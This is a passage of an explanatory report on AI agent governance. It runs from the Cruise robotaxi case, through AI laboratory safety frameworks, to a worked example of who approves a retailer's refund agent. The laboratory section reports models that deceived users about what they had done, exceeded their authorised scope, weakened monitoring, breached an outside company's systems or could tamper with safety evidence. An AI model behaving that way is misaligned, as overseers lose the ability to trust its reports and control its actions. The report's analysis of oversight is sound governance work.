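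The commission took longer to decide its penalty. In January 2024, Cruise offered to pay $75,000, and a judge refused to send the case to mediation (CPUC, 2024). In June the commission set the fine at $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days when Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the pedestrian $8 million, about 70 times the fine. A fine of that size would do little to deter a company that can afford a robotaxi fleet, so most of the deterrence has to come from the threat of losing its permits.

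### Evidence from the company's own cameras

Cruise's cameras recorded the dragging, so regulators could eventually check the company's account. But Cruise held the recording and chose what to show first. Without the tip from another agency, the DMV might have gone on believing that the car had stopped and not moved again.

The 2026 rules give the DMV better ways to get information. It can demand video and other records at short notice, and a company that fails to respond risks its permit. Companies sign their applications under penalty of perjury. They must also report every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and has to be retrieved or driven away. San Francisco had been counting such incidents from 911 calls.

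The rules require each car to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian after the collision. The DMV can ask for later footage, but the rules still don't guarantee that it exists. The DMV should require cars to keep recording until a person has confirmed that they are safe to move.

Companies also help decide what counts as a failure. During testing, they used to report disengagements, when the car's self-driving system is switched off. They now report cases in which the driver took over because of a system failure that affected the driving. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* explains that this avoids large numbers of reports about routine deactivations. The aim is sensible, but the company has to judge why the driver took over, and its next application looks better if it leaves out doubtful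 cases. The DMV could check a random sample of takeovers, including ones the company did not report.

### Two regulators and a city without a veto

The San Francisco City Attorney pointed out in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) that the two regulators had overlapping powers. When the city complained about stopped cars and fire engines, the commission deferred to the DMV's approval of the operating area. As a result, the commission expanded the service without either regulator publicly saying how many blocked streets would be too many. Having two regulators helped after the collision, because officials could compare what Cruise had told different agencies. To keep that benefit and ensure that safety objections are answered, the state could require the commission to get a written response to each one from the DMV before it votes.

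Los Angeles asked the commission to let cities decide how many driverless cars could operate and where. The commission refused to delegate its authority, leaving cities to enforce traffic laws and local ordinances.

Cities have a good claim to a say because their residents share the streets with the cars, even if they never ride in one. San Francisco also had information the state did not require companies to report. The commission itself accepted that minor incidents and near misses might give early warning of serious ones.

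But a city government does not represent everyone the decision affects. Cruise's request drew 39 letters of support, including letters from the American Council of the Blind and the National Federation of the Blind, whose members cannot drive themselves. San Francisco's own disability office opposed the request. A city government will hear much more from bus passengers stuck behind a stopped car than from blind residents who could have travelled alone if the service had expanded. If every city had a veto, a company might also need a dozen approvals to serve one metropolitan area, and some cities could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting taxi drivers.

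The collision is weaker evidence for a veto than it first appears. The city had warned mainly about cars stopping in the wrong place, but the pedestrian suffered further harm because a car moved. Even if the commission had voted no in August, Cruise could still have sent driverless cars to that corner at 9.30 pm, provided it did not charge for the ride. A refusal would probably have meant fewer cars on the streets and made such a collision less likely, but nobody can say it would have prevented this one.

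Since then, California has given local officials some power to stop the cars but none to approve them. In an emergency, they can send an electronic message closing off an area, and companies must direct their cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. Since July 2026, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice that the company must forward to the DMV. Companies must also notify a city in writing before operating there.

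This division is reasonable in emergencies, when the firefighters on the scene know more than a state office does. It is less effective for a problem that builds up over months, like the 92 stops, because the DMV may investigate a credible report from a city but does not have to. Cities could be given the right to force a review, and the DMV could be required to publish its decision and reasons within, say, 30 days. The DMV would then have to consider residents' evidence, even if the city could not block the service.

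### What carries over to software agents

A company can copy the three stages fairly directly. The retailer's refund agent could first work with a person approving each payment, then act alone on a limited set of refunds, and only later handle refunds for all customers. Its operating area might be refunds under $100, in one currency, while finance staff are on duty. The retailer could also require a report whenever the agent gets stuck halfway through a refund, as well as when it pays the wrong amount.

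A state regulator would find the DMV's permit system much harder to copy for AI agents. The DMV oversees a few vehicle models that all do the same job, and it can measure their experience in miles. One retailer might run 200 agents with different tools and instructions, and 50,000 refunds handled by one agent would reveal little about another that edits contracts. State permits make more sense for a few dangerous tasks that many companies want to automate, such as prescribing medicine. For most other agents, a regulator could at best require each company to name who decides when an agent may act and to report serious failures.

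The DMV lists seven changes that need its approval before a company can make them on deployed cars, including new types of road, a new vehicle model and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. New driving software is not on the list. Requiring approval for every update would delay urgent repairs, but without that requirement a company can change how its whole fleet responds to a collision under a permit granted for an older version. Agents make this problem harder because their model, instructions and tools can all change within a week, whereas a car's brakes and a city's streets stay much the same. A company that copied the DMV's list for its agents would miss the changes most likely to matter.

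Outsiders also see less of what an agent does. Passers-by could call 911 when a car blocked a junction, but bystanders would not see an agent refuse a valid refund. A regulator of agents would therefore depend even more on company records than the DMV did, and would have more reason to require logs that the company cannot edit.

Pulling over after a problem is usually the safe thing for a car to do, and San Francisco's main complaint was about cars that didn't. Agents have recovery routines too, such as retrying a payment that seems to have failed. If the first payment did go through, the retry pays the customer a second time. The finance director should therefore treat retries as a separate action class that needs its own permission, even if the agent already has permission to pay.

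## Safety committees at AI laboratories

Before a retailer can build a refund agent on a new model, the laboratory that trained it has to decide whether to release it. The largest laboratories make this decision under a safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before anyone uses or releases it. The frameworks mainly concern catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control.

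The laboratories also use their own models as agents to write code and run experiments. Someone there decides what those agents may do without approval, but the frameworks cover that decision in much less detail.

### Who decides under each framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, centres on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers posed by the company's models, the safeguards in place and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues check it for weaknesses. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. According to AI Productivity, co-founder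 Jared Kaplan became the Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2024 version of the policy.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, sit above the chief executive and the officer. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, as Fortune reported in October 2026 in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Normally the chief executive and the officer tell both bodies what they have decided. But both bodies must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead if the case for it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose it.

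Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. If a model reaches the "High" capability threshold in a dangerous area, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release the model.

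Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and policies, its main rule is that an internal body must approve a safety case before the company deploys a model broadly. Google says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Offshore operators also write safety cases, but they have to convince an outside regulator.

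| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the decider receives | A Risk Report by internal experts, with colleagues' criticisms | Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group | A safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | The Launch Review forum |
| Who is above the decider | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must both approve if marginal risk is a major argument | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions | The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of Google's parent, Alphabet, complements the forum |

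Only Google's arrangement clearly gives the decision to a committee. OpenAI's committee advises, and at Anthropic two people decide. Two named people are easier to hold to account than a committee, though a committee may be harder for a single executive to override. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April update, calls the update's new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment. The second criticism applies to all three companies, because each proposes the release, supplies most of the evidence and makes the decision.

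### Standards that depend on rivals

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both made their commitments depend more on what competitors do. OpenAI had promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that after the April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the same update as a tightening, with stronger requirements for what counts as sufficient protection.

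Anthropic changed its policy on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0. Earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It later clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

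This argument is serious because a pause by one company might do little to reduce the total risk. But two companies can each cite the other to justify continuing, even if neither would have gone ahead alone. Executives also have to judge a rival's safeguards from the outside while wanting to release their own model. Anthropic's requirement for approval by the board and the trust is therefore well placed, because it applies when the safety argument supports what the company already wants to do. In April, the trust also gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

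In August 2026, OpenAI said it was again rewriting its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had concluded that an upcoming system, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

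The company is revising the test while its own models are reaching the highest threshold, although rules written before such models existed probably need rewriting. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This process gives some protection, but Anthropic still issued five versions in less than five months in 2026, and anyone relying on a commitment had to check whether the latest version still included it.

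### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

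Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal why the company had scrapped the release of a new model. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of alignment test, which measure how closely a model's behavior matches what people want from it. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization," continuing with tasks without asking permission and at times using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

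The second fault matters only if the agent can act. OpenAI could in principle have released the model as an advisor, with software that blocked every action until a person approved it. But approval works badly with a deceptive agent, because the person needs an accurate account of what the agent has already done. Together, the two faults were a better reason to withhold the model than either alone.

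It is not publicly clear who made the decision. If OpenAI followed its framework, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the leadership accepted it. An agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its actions would be harder to control, but neither fault fits neatly among the dangers that Fortune listed when it described the framework, such as help with biological weapons or hacking. Jain's explanation was that the model fell short of company standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI may therefore have relied on standards that are broader than the framework's thresholds and harder for outsiders to check.

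The refusal was expensive, but it did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026), and had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The tests did not compare Astra with the shelved model, so they cannot show how much the delay helped. The episode shows that people inside a laboratory can find a fault and stop a release, at least when the delay is a matter of weeks. It leaves open what would happen if the delay were a year and a rival were about to overtake the laboratory.

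### Permissions inside the laboratory

A decision not to release a model doesn't settle how the laboratory's own staff and agents may use it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, but Claude's role clearly grew quickly.

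All three companies have rules about internal use. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover an internal model if the company decides that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, either from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automating research. The reports must always cover a model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

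Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the review before internal deployment. It also covers sandboxes, which are closed environments for running a model, and the monitoring of what Claude does inside the company. It claims that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through customers' use. If that is right, a committee that concentrates on releases gives most of its attention to the smaller of the two risks.

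OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes. Before and during internal deployment, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes starting earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation before a laboratory continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

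These rules mostly apply to a model or a training run. Permissions are narrower. Once a laboratory has approved a model for internal use, one agent built on it might only read the results of experiments, while another rewrites the code that trains its successor. A laboratory could sort such permissions by what the agent might damage:

| Permission for a research agent | What could go wrong | Who could grant it |
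|---|---|---|
| Read the results of experiments | The agent exposes confidential data | The research team |
| Start training runs within a fixed budget | It wastes computing time or crowds out other work | The manager who controls the computers |
| Change the code that trains the next model | The next model inherits a fault that nobody notices | The responsible officer, with a reviewer from outside the team |
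| Change the tests or the monitoring | The company loses the evidence it needs to judge the agent | Nobody; the agent only advises |

The last two rows reflect a danger that Anthropic's policy describes. A system that a laboratory uses extensively might have the chance to manipulate how its successors learn and to tamper with the evidence people use to assess its safety. OpenAI's agents have already taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. The August Risk Report also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of the risks from misaligned models. A model may well spot mistakes in a long document, but its opinion can't be an independent check on a report about models like itself.

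Small steps could get past these rules too. If a team lets an agent start runs on eight processors, then 80, then 800, each step could seem too small to count as the start of "fully autonomous research". Claude's share of Anthropic's work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, the longest gap permitted between two Risk Reports.

The thresholds for outside scrutiny are much higher. Anthropic must get an external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has removed important information from the public version. A model counts as highly capable only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, so leading a quarter of the work is not enough by itself.

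An AI agent can harm other companies even when a laboratory uses it only internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure during an internal test, according to Fortune (2026), although nobody had decided to release them. This incident contradicts any claim by laboratories that internal mistakes affect only them. Laboratories might also argue that they can watch their own agents more closely than any customer could. Anthropic's goals include keeping central logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems.

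On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That is correct, so a company that refuses to release a model should then decide separately which permissions the model keeps inside the company.

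### The government overrules a laboratory

A laboratory's approval need not be final, as a US executive order showed in June 2026. The order told federal agencies to develop classified tests for identifying "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (Internet Governance Project, 2026). Participation was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

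On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will probably not regard the 30-day access as optional.

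The intervention shows that a government can demote a model against the company's wishes, and faster than most company committees could meet. It is much weaker evidence about whose judgment was better. The models might have returned because Anthropic had fixed a real problem, or because the department had overreacted. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what evidence the department had in June and what had changed by July.

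Classified tests make it difficult to check whether officials treat every company alike, though there are good reasons to keep some tests secret. A detailed test for cyberattacks, for example, could help attackers. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration would not publish information about its framework. California's DMV was more accountable when it suspended Cruise, because it gave its legal grounds in writing and Cruise could request a hearing.

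Withdrawing a whole model also cuts off every customer, whatever they use it for. A retailer whose refund agent ran on one of the two models would have lost access, as would any user the government was worried about. But withdrawing a model from customers does not by itself restrict what the laboratory's own agents may do.

The power to overrule a committee can make it more careful, because executives know they may lose the product after a bad release. It could also make the committee lazy. If officials have had a model for 30 days without objecting, an executive under pressure might treat their silence as approval. But the officials may have tested only for threats to national security, and a deceptive refund agent could easily pass such a test.

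### Expertise without much independence

A laboratory's own safety committee can learn things about a model that outsiders can't easily find out. Its members can talk to the people who trained the model, repeat a worrying test and check whether a fault also existed in the previous version. A regulator with a month's access would struggle to do all of that, and a customer could do almost none of it.

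Safety committees can also get a company to pause training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, according to Fortune. In one of those incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, so commercial pressure does not always prevent a pause.

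The public mostly hears about refusals that a laboratory's leaders supported. If OpenAI's leaders rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, they would have little reason to announce it. A few well-known refusals therefore can't show how often leaders overrule safety staff.

The decisions also depend heavily on a few executives. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 staff to safety work and that Amodei considered a six-week delay "very substantial". The pause may have been a good decision, but the policy did not clearly require it, and a chief executive with the discretion to pause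 releases can also decide when to resume them.

Outsiders have trouble checking whether companies keep even their written promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). At Anthropic, an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. When external reviewers assess a Risk Report, they may receive it a week after the board and the trust do, and then have 30 days to comment. Their comments could therefore arrive more than five weeks after the chief executive and the officer made their decision.

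Employees are a partial substitute for outside reviewers. Anthropic promises to show the full Risk Reports to at least 200 of them, lets staff report breaches anonymously, and does not let non-disparagement agreements stop anyone from raising safety concerns. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision also began with worried researchers. Staff may own shares and want the company to do well, but they will see a danger long before it appears in a published report.

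Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. Vonk (2026) writes in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that they get a desk, a badge and a laptop. Amodei wants legislation to require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Embedded evaluators could see which permissions agents hold, which a reader of a Risk Report usually cannot, but this access alone would not let them refuse a dangerous promotion.

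Someone who does not report to the chief executive should be able to refuse an AI agent a few permissions. Anthropic's trust already approves external reviewers, so it could appoint one whose consent the company needs before an agent may change the code that trains its successor. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee could do the same. This would slow research while competitors carry on. The slowdown would be limited if the list of permissions stayed short, because researchers could keep using the agent as an advisor on that code while they waited for an answer.

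## Choosing who decides for one company's agent: a worked example

A mid-sized online retailer has no AI safety committee, and no regulator issues permits for its refund agent, so the company has to divide the decisions among its own managers. Suppose it takes 50,000 orders a month, worth $3 million. Its agent drafts refunds, server restarts and database changes, and a member of staff approves each one. The engineers want the agent to act alone on all three. (The nightly currency corrections already have their own change record, so the figures below leave them out.)

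### Four action classes

The retailer treats restarting a web server and restarting the payment service as separate action classes. Ten identical web servers display the shop's pages, so customers hardly notice when one restarts, but there is only one payment service, and nobody can buy anything while it is down. The retailer leaves decisions on refunds above $100 to staff for now.

| | Refunds up to $100 | Restarting one web server | Restarting the payment service | Database changes |
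|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff undo a mistake? | Rarely, because the customer has the money | Yes, within two minutes | Partly; payments resume, but some customers have left | Partly; a backup restores old records but loses the orders placed since |
| Worst plausible loss | $100, or $10,000 a day if a fault repeats until it reaches a daily cap | $50 in abandoned purchases | $10,000 in lost sales, if the restart disrupts other work on payments | $100,000, if the retailer loses a day's orders |
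| Who bears it | The retailer if the agent pays too much, the customer if it pays too little | The retailer | The retailer, and any customer it charges twice | The retailer, and customers whose orders disappear |
| Number a month | 5,000 | 100 | 4 | 20 |
| Time to complete 299 clean runs | Under two days | Three months | Over six years | 15 months |

The last row uses 299 because that many runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, according to the exact formula in *reliability and confidence for pass fail data* (2021).

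But 1% is the wrong standard for most of these classes, because some mistakes cost far more than others. A wrong refund costs the retailer at most $100, while a bad database change could cost it $100,000. The number of clean runs needed is three times the loss from a mistake, divided by the cost of asking a person, which is the formula used earlier for currency corrections.

| | Refunds up to $100 | Restarting one web server | Restarting the payment service | Database changes |
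|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking a person | $1 | $5 | $1,000 | $50 |
| Loss from a mistake | $100 | $50 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Clean runs needed | 300 | 30 | 30 | 6,000 |
| Time needed | Under two days | Nine days | Seven and a half months | 25 years |

Waiting for approval to restart the payment service costs the shop roughly $1,000 in lost sales, because the engineer on call takes about 15 minutes to respond. The shop can therefore justify letting the agent restart it without approval after a much shorter record of clean runs than the 1% standard would require. For database changes, approval costs little and a mistake could cost as much as $100,000, so 15 months of clean runs would not be nearly enough. Most bad changes would cost far less, but even at $10,000 the agent would need two and a half years of clean runs.

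### Where a count is enough

Two days is too short a trial for refunds, even though it provides enough cases for the calculation. The 299 refunds might all come from a quiet Tuesday and Wednesday in March, with no Christmas returns and no organised fraud. The retailer could instead have the fraud team carefully check 13 randomly chosen drafts a day for 30 days, a total of 390. If the team catches four out of five errors planted by a colleague, a month with no real errors found would put the upper limit on the failure rate just below 1%.

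A rule that allows no failures will also reject many good agents. An agent that fails once in 200 runs fails half as often as the 1% standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. The retailer could decide beforehand to accept one failure in 473 runs, which gives the same confidence. That would mean checking a few more refund drafts each day, but it would stretch the trial for database changes from 15 months to almost two years.

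The agent would probably not stay the same for that long. If the vendor replaces the model every six months, the agent will make about 120 database changes on each version. Making 120 changes without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 2.5%, and the count has to restart when the model is replaced.

A rule can therefore promote the agent from advising to acting for small refunds and web-server restarts. The cap on daily refunds has to limit the losses from a fault that repeats all weekend, because a count of separate refunds is only weak evidence that no such fault will occur. For the payment service and the database, someone has to judge other kinds of evidence.

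### Rehearsals, replays and smaller losses

For payment-service restarts, engineers could run 30 rehearsals on a test copy in a couple of days instead of waiting seven and a half months. In ten of them, someone else would have a permit open for work on the payment system, so the agent should leave the service alone. An agent that restarted it anyway would be making the same mistake as the operators on Piper Alpha, but the retailer would find out without losing sales. A rehearsal can't reproduce everything about a real outage, so the person who decides has to judge how closely the test copy resembles the live service.

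For the database, engineers could replay the last two years of changes, 480 in all, on a copy. If the agent got every one right, its failure rate on similar changes could still be as high as about 0.6%. At $100,000 per failure, that is an expected loss of up to about $600 per change. An administrator's approval costs $50, so even a perfect replay would not justify letting the agent change the database without approval.

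Reducing the worst possible loss helps much more than lengthening the record. Suppose a permit limits the agent to one planned job, run in small batches, with a tested backup and no power to delete anything. If the worst loss falls to $1,000, the agent needs 60 clean runs instead of 6,000, and the replay provides 480. The administrator still has to confirm that the limits work, because the calculation depends on them.

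### Who holds each power

The retailer can now assign the powers to propose, supply evidence, decide, veto and demote.

| | Refunds up to $100 | Restarting one web server | Restarting the payment service | Database changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do alone | Pay up to $100 per order and $10,000 a day in total; staff handle refusals | Restart one server at a time, up to three times an hour | Restart the service if payments have stopped and no permit is open | Carry out one planned job under a permit; otherwise only advise |
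| Proposes | Refund team manager | Web engineer | Payments engineer | Engineer who needs the change |
| Supplies evidence | Fraud team, from its daily checks | Operations staff, from server logs | Engineer from another team, from rehearsals | Engineer from another team, from replays |
| Decides | Finance director, by a rule set in advance | Operations director, by a rule set in advance | Operations director, by judgement | Database administrator, by judgement, for each job |
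| Can veto | Head of customer service | Head of security | Database administrator | Finance director, if the job affects payments |
| Can demote at once | Refund or fraud staff on duty | Engineer on duty | Engineer on duty | Administrator on duty |
| Automatic demotion | Two errors in 50 checked refunds | A fourth restart needed within an hour | A restart that does not bring payments back | A batch that changes an unexpected number of records |
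| Expiry | 90 days | 180 days | 90 days | End of the permit, at most two hours |

The head of customer service has a veto over refunds because customer service is the first department to hear about errors that hurt only the customer. Wrongly refusing a refund is one of those errors, so the agent may pay a refund by itself but may not refuse one.

The operations director wants the payment service back quickly and could underestimate the danger of restarting it in the middle of other work. The database administrator knows what other work is under way, so he or she can veto the restart. The head of security can veto web-server restarts because a restart wipes the server's memory, which may hold the only evidence of a break-in.

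When a permission expires, the agent goes back to drafting for approval, so a director who forgets to renew it causes delay rather than damage. If the agent gets a new model, tool or credential, the permission ends early and the decision goes through the screening described earlier. Anyone on duty can demote the agent without a director's consent, but only the decider for that class can restore its permission.

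Eight or nine roles may be too many for a company of this size, but one person can hold several of them, as long as the person who proposes a promotion does not also supply the evidence or make the decision. Checking 13 refunds a day at five minutes each takes only about an hour, while approving all 5,000 at $1 each costs $5,000 a month.

### If the agent starts to see health data

Suppose the retailer starts selling blood-glucose monitors, and customers who return them explain why in a comment box. Some mention a diagnosis. The agent reads the comments to decide whether a refund is due, and it also writes to the warehouse about returns.

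Reading did not appear in the table because little could go wrong, but now it needs its own action class. If the agent copies a diagnosis into a message to the warehouse, nobody can undo the disclosure, and the customer bears the harm. The refund record doesn't help assess this risk, because the agent can pay the right amount and still reveal the diagnosis.

If the retailer puts the harm from one disclosure at $10,000 and approval still costs $1, a separate count would require 30,000 clean cases from the agent. At 50 returned monitors a month, that would take 50 years. The $10,000 is also the company's estimate of harm to its customers, who might put it much higher.

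The assignments would change as follows.

| | Before | With health data |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds for monitors | The agent pays up to $100 alone | The agent drafts and staff approve |
| Who decides what the agent may read | Nobody in particular | Privacy officer |
| Who can veto refund permissions | Head of customer service | Head of customer service or privacy officer |
| Who checks the sample | Fraud team | A reviewer with permission to see health data |
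| Database replays | A copy of the real records | Invented customers |
| Expiry for refunds of monitors | 90 days | 30 days, if the agent regains permission |
| Demotion trigger | Two errors in 50 checked refunds | One disclosure |

Web-server restarts and refunds for shoes and lamps stay as they were. Anthropic made a similar exception when it kept manual approval as the starting mode for customers with its health-privacy settings.

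The retailer might avoid most of these changes by filtering out the comments before the agent sees them. To pay a refund, the agent needs the order number, the price and confirmation that the parcel has arrived, but not a diagnosis. Some customers will type medical details into other boxes, so the privacy officer should test the filter with invented examples before letting the agent refund monitors again. Staff would still have to read the comments in disputed cases.

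### How two published schemes choose the decider

*AI Agents in Action* (2026), a World Economic Forum guide produced with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes that companies write an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile for each agent in each workflow. The profile lists which of the agent's actions are permitted, conditional or prohibited. For each action with serious consequences, it also records whether staff can reverse the action and who has to approve it.

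A named person, the "accountable risk owner", decides by approving the agent's initial authority and every later expansion. A deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results in its workflow, must also sign off before it goes live. After that, an on-call operations owner supervises the agent and intervenes if it exceeds its authority. At the retailer, the finance director would be the risk owner for refunds, and the refund team manager would be the deployment owner.

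The scheme is stricter than the retailer's table in one respect. It requires new evidence and a recorded signature for every expansion, so a rule could not automatically promote the refund agent, even if the finance director had written it. The retailer should probably require that signature too. Signing would take a few minutes, and the director might first notice that the clean month was unusually quiet.

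The guide is less demanding about evidence. It requires thresholds for promotion but lets each company set the numbers, so a retailer could complete the profile and still promote an agent after 50 successes. But the profile lists the kinds of data an agent handles, and a change of context reopens the approval. Starting to sell glucose monitors would therefore trigger a review, even if the refund team saw them as just another product.

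Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a "delegation envelope", a set of actions that an organisation authorises in advance. In their notation, the envelope is

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

Here A contains every action the agent could take, and an action a belongs to the envelope D only if it passes all four tests. For a $60 refund, the tests might be:

| Test | Question for the refund |
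|---|---|
| σ, the meaning of the task | Did the customer ask for a refund on this order, rather than a replacement? |
| ε, the evidence | Does the current order record show that the parcel came back? |
| π, the method | Is the agent using the approved payment tool? |
| ι, the authority | Is the total for this order within $100? |

The agent acts inside the envelope and asks at the boundary. Outside the envelope, it must pass the case to a person or do nothing. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a travel agent program may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200, but it needs approval for a foreign trip.

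The organisation approves the rules instead of each action, which is also how the retailer handles small refunds. But Armesto and Kolb do not specify who in the organisation should approve the rules. Under their definition, the engineer who wants the agent promoted could both write and approve the envelope, unless company policy prevents this. Their paper is a conceptual proposal with no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that companies with envelopes have fewer accidents.

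Their most useful point for the retailer is that two actions can each be acceptable when the sequence is not, as when one person drafts a payment and then approves it. The refund agent may pay up to $100 and, under a permit, may correct refund records, so it could raise a refund from $20 to $90 and then pay it. Each step would be allowed on its own, and none of the four columns in the retailer's table covers the combination. If the agent has changed a refund's record, the payment system should hold the refund until a person has looked at it.

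### A law that requires a signature

European law already specifies who must approve an investment firm's trading algorithms. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), "a person designated by the senior management" must authorise an algorithm that places orders on financial markets before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. The firm must also record who made each material change and who approved it.

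The requirement still applies. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, explains how supervisors should interpret the regulation. Britain kept the same sentence after leaving the EU, and it is still in the FCA handbook, the rulebook of the country's financial regulator.

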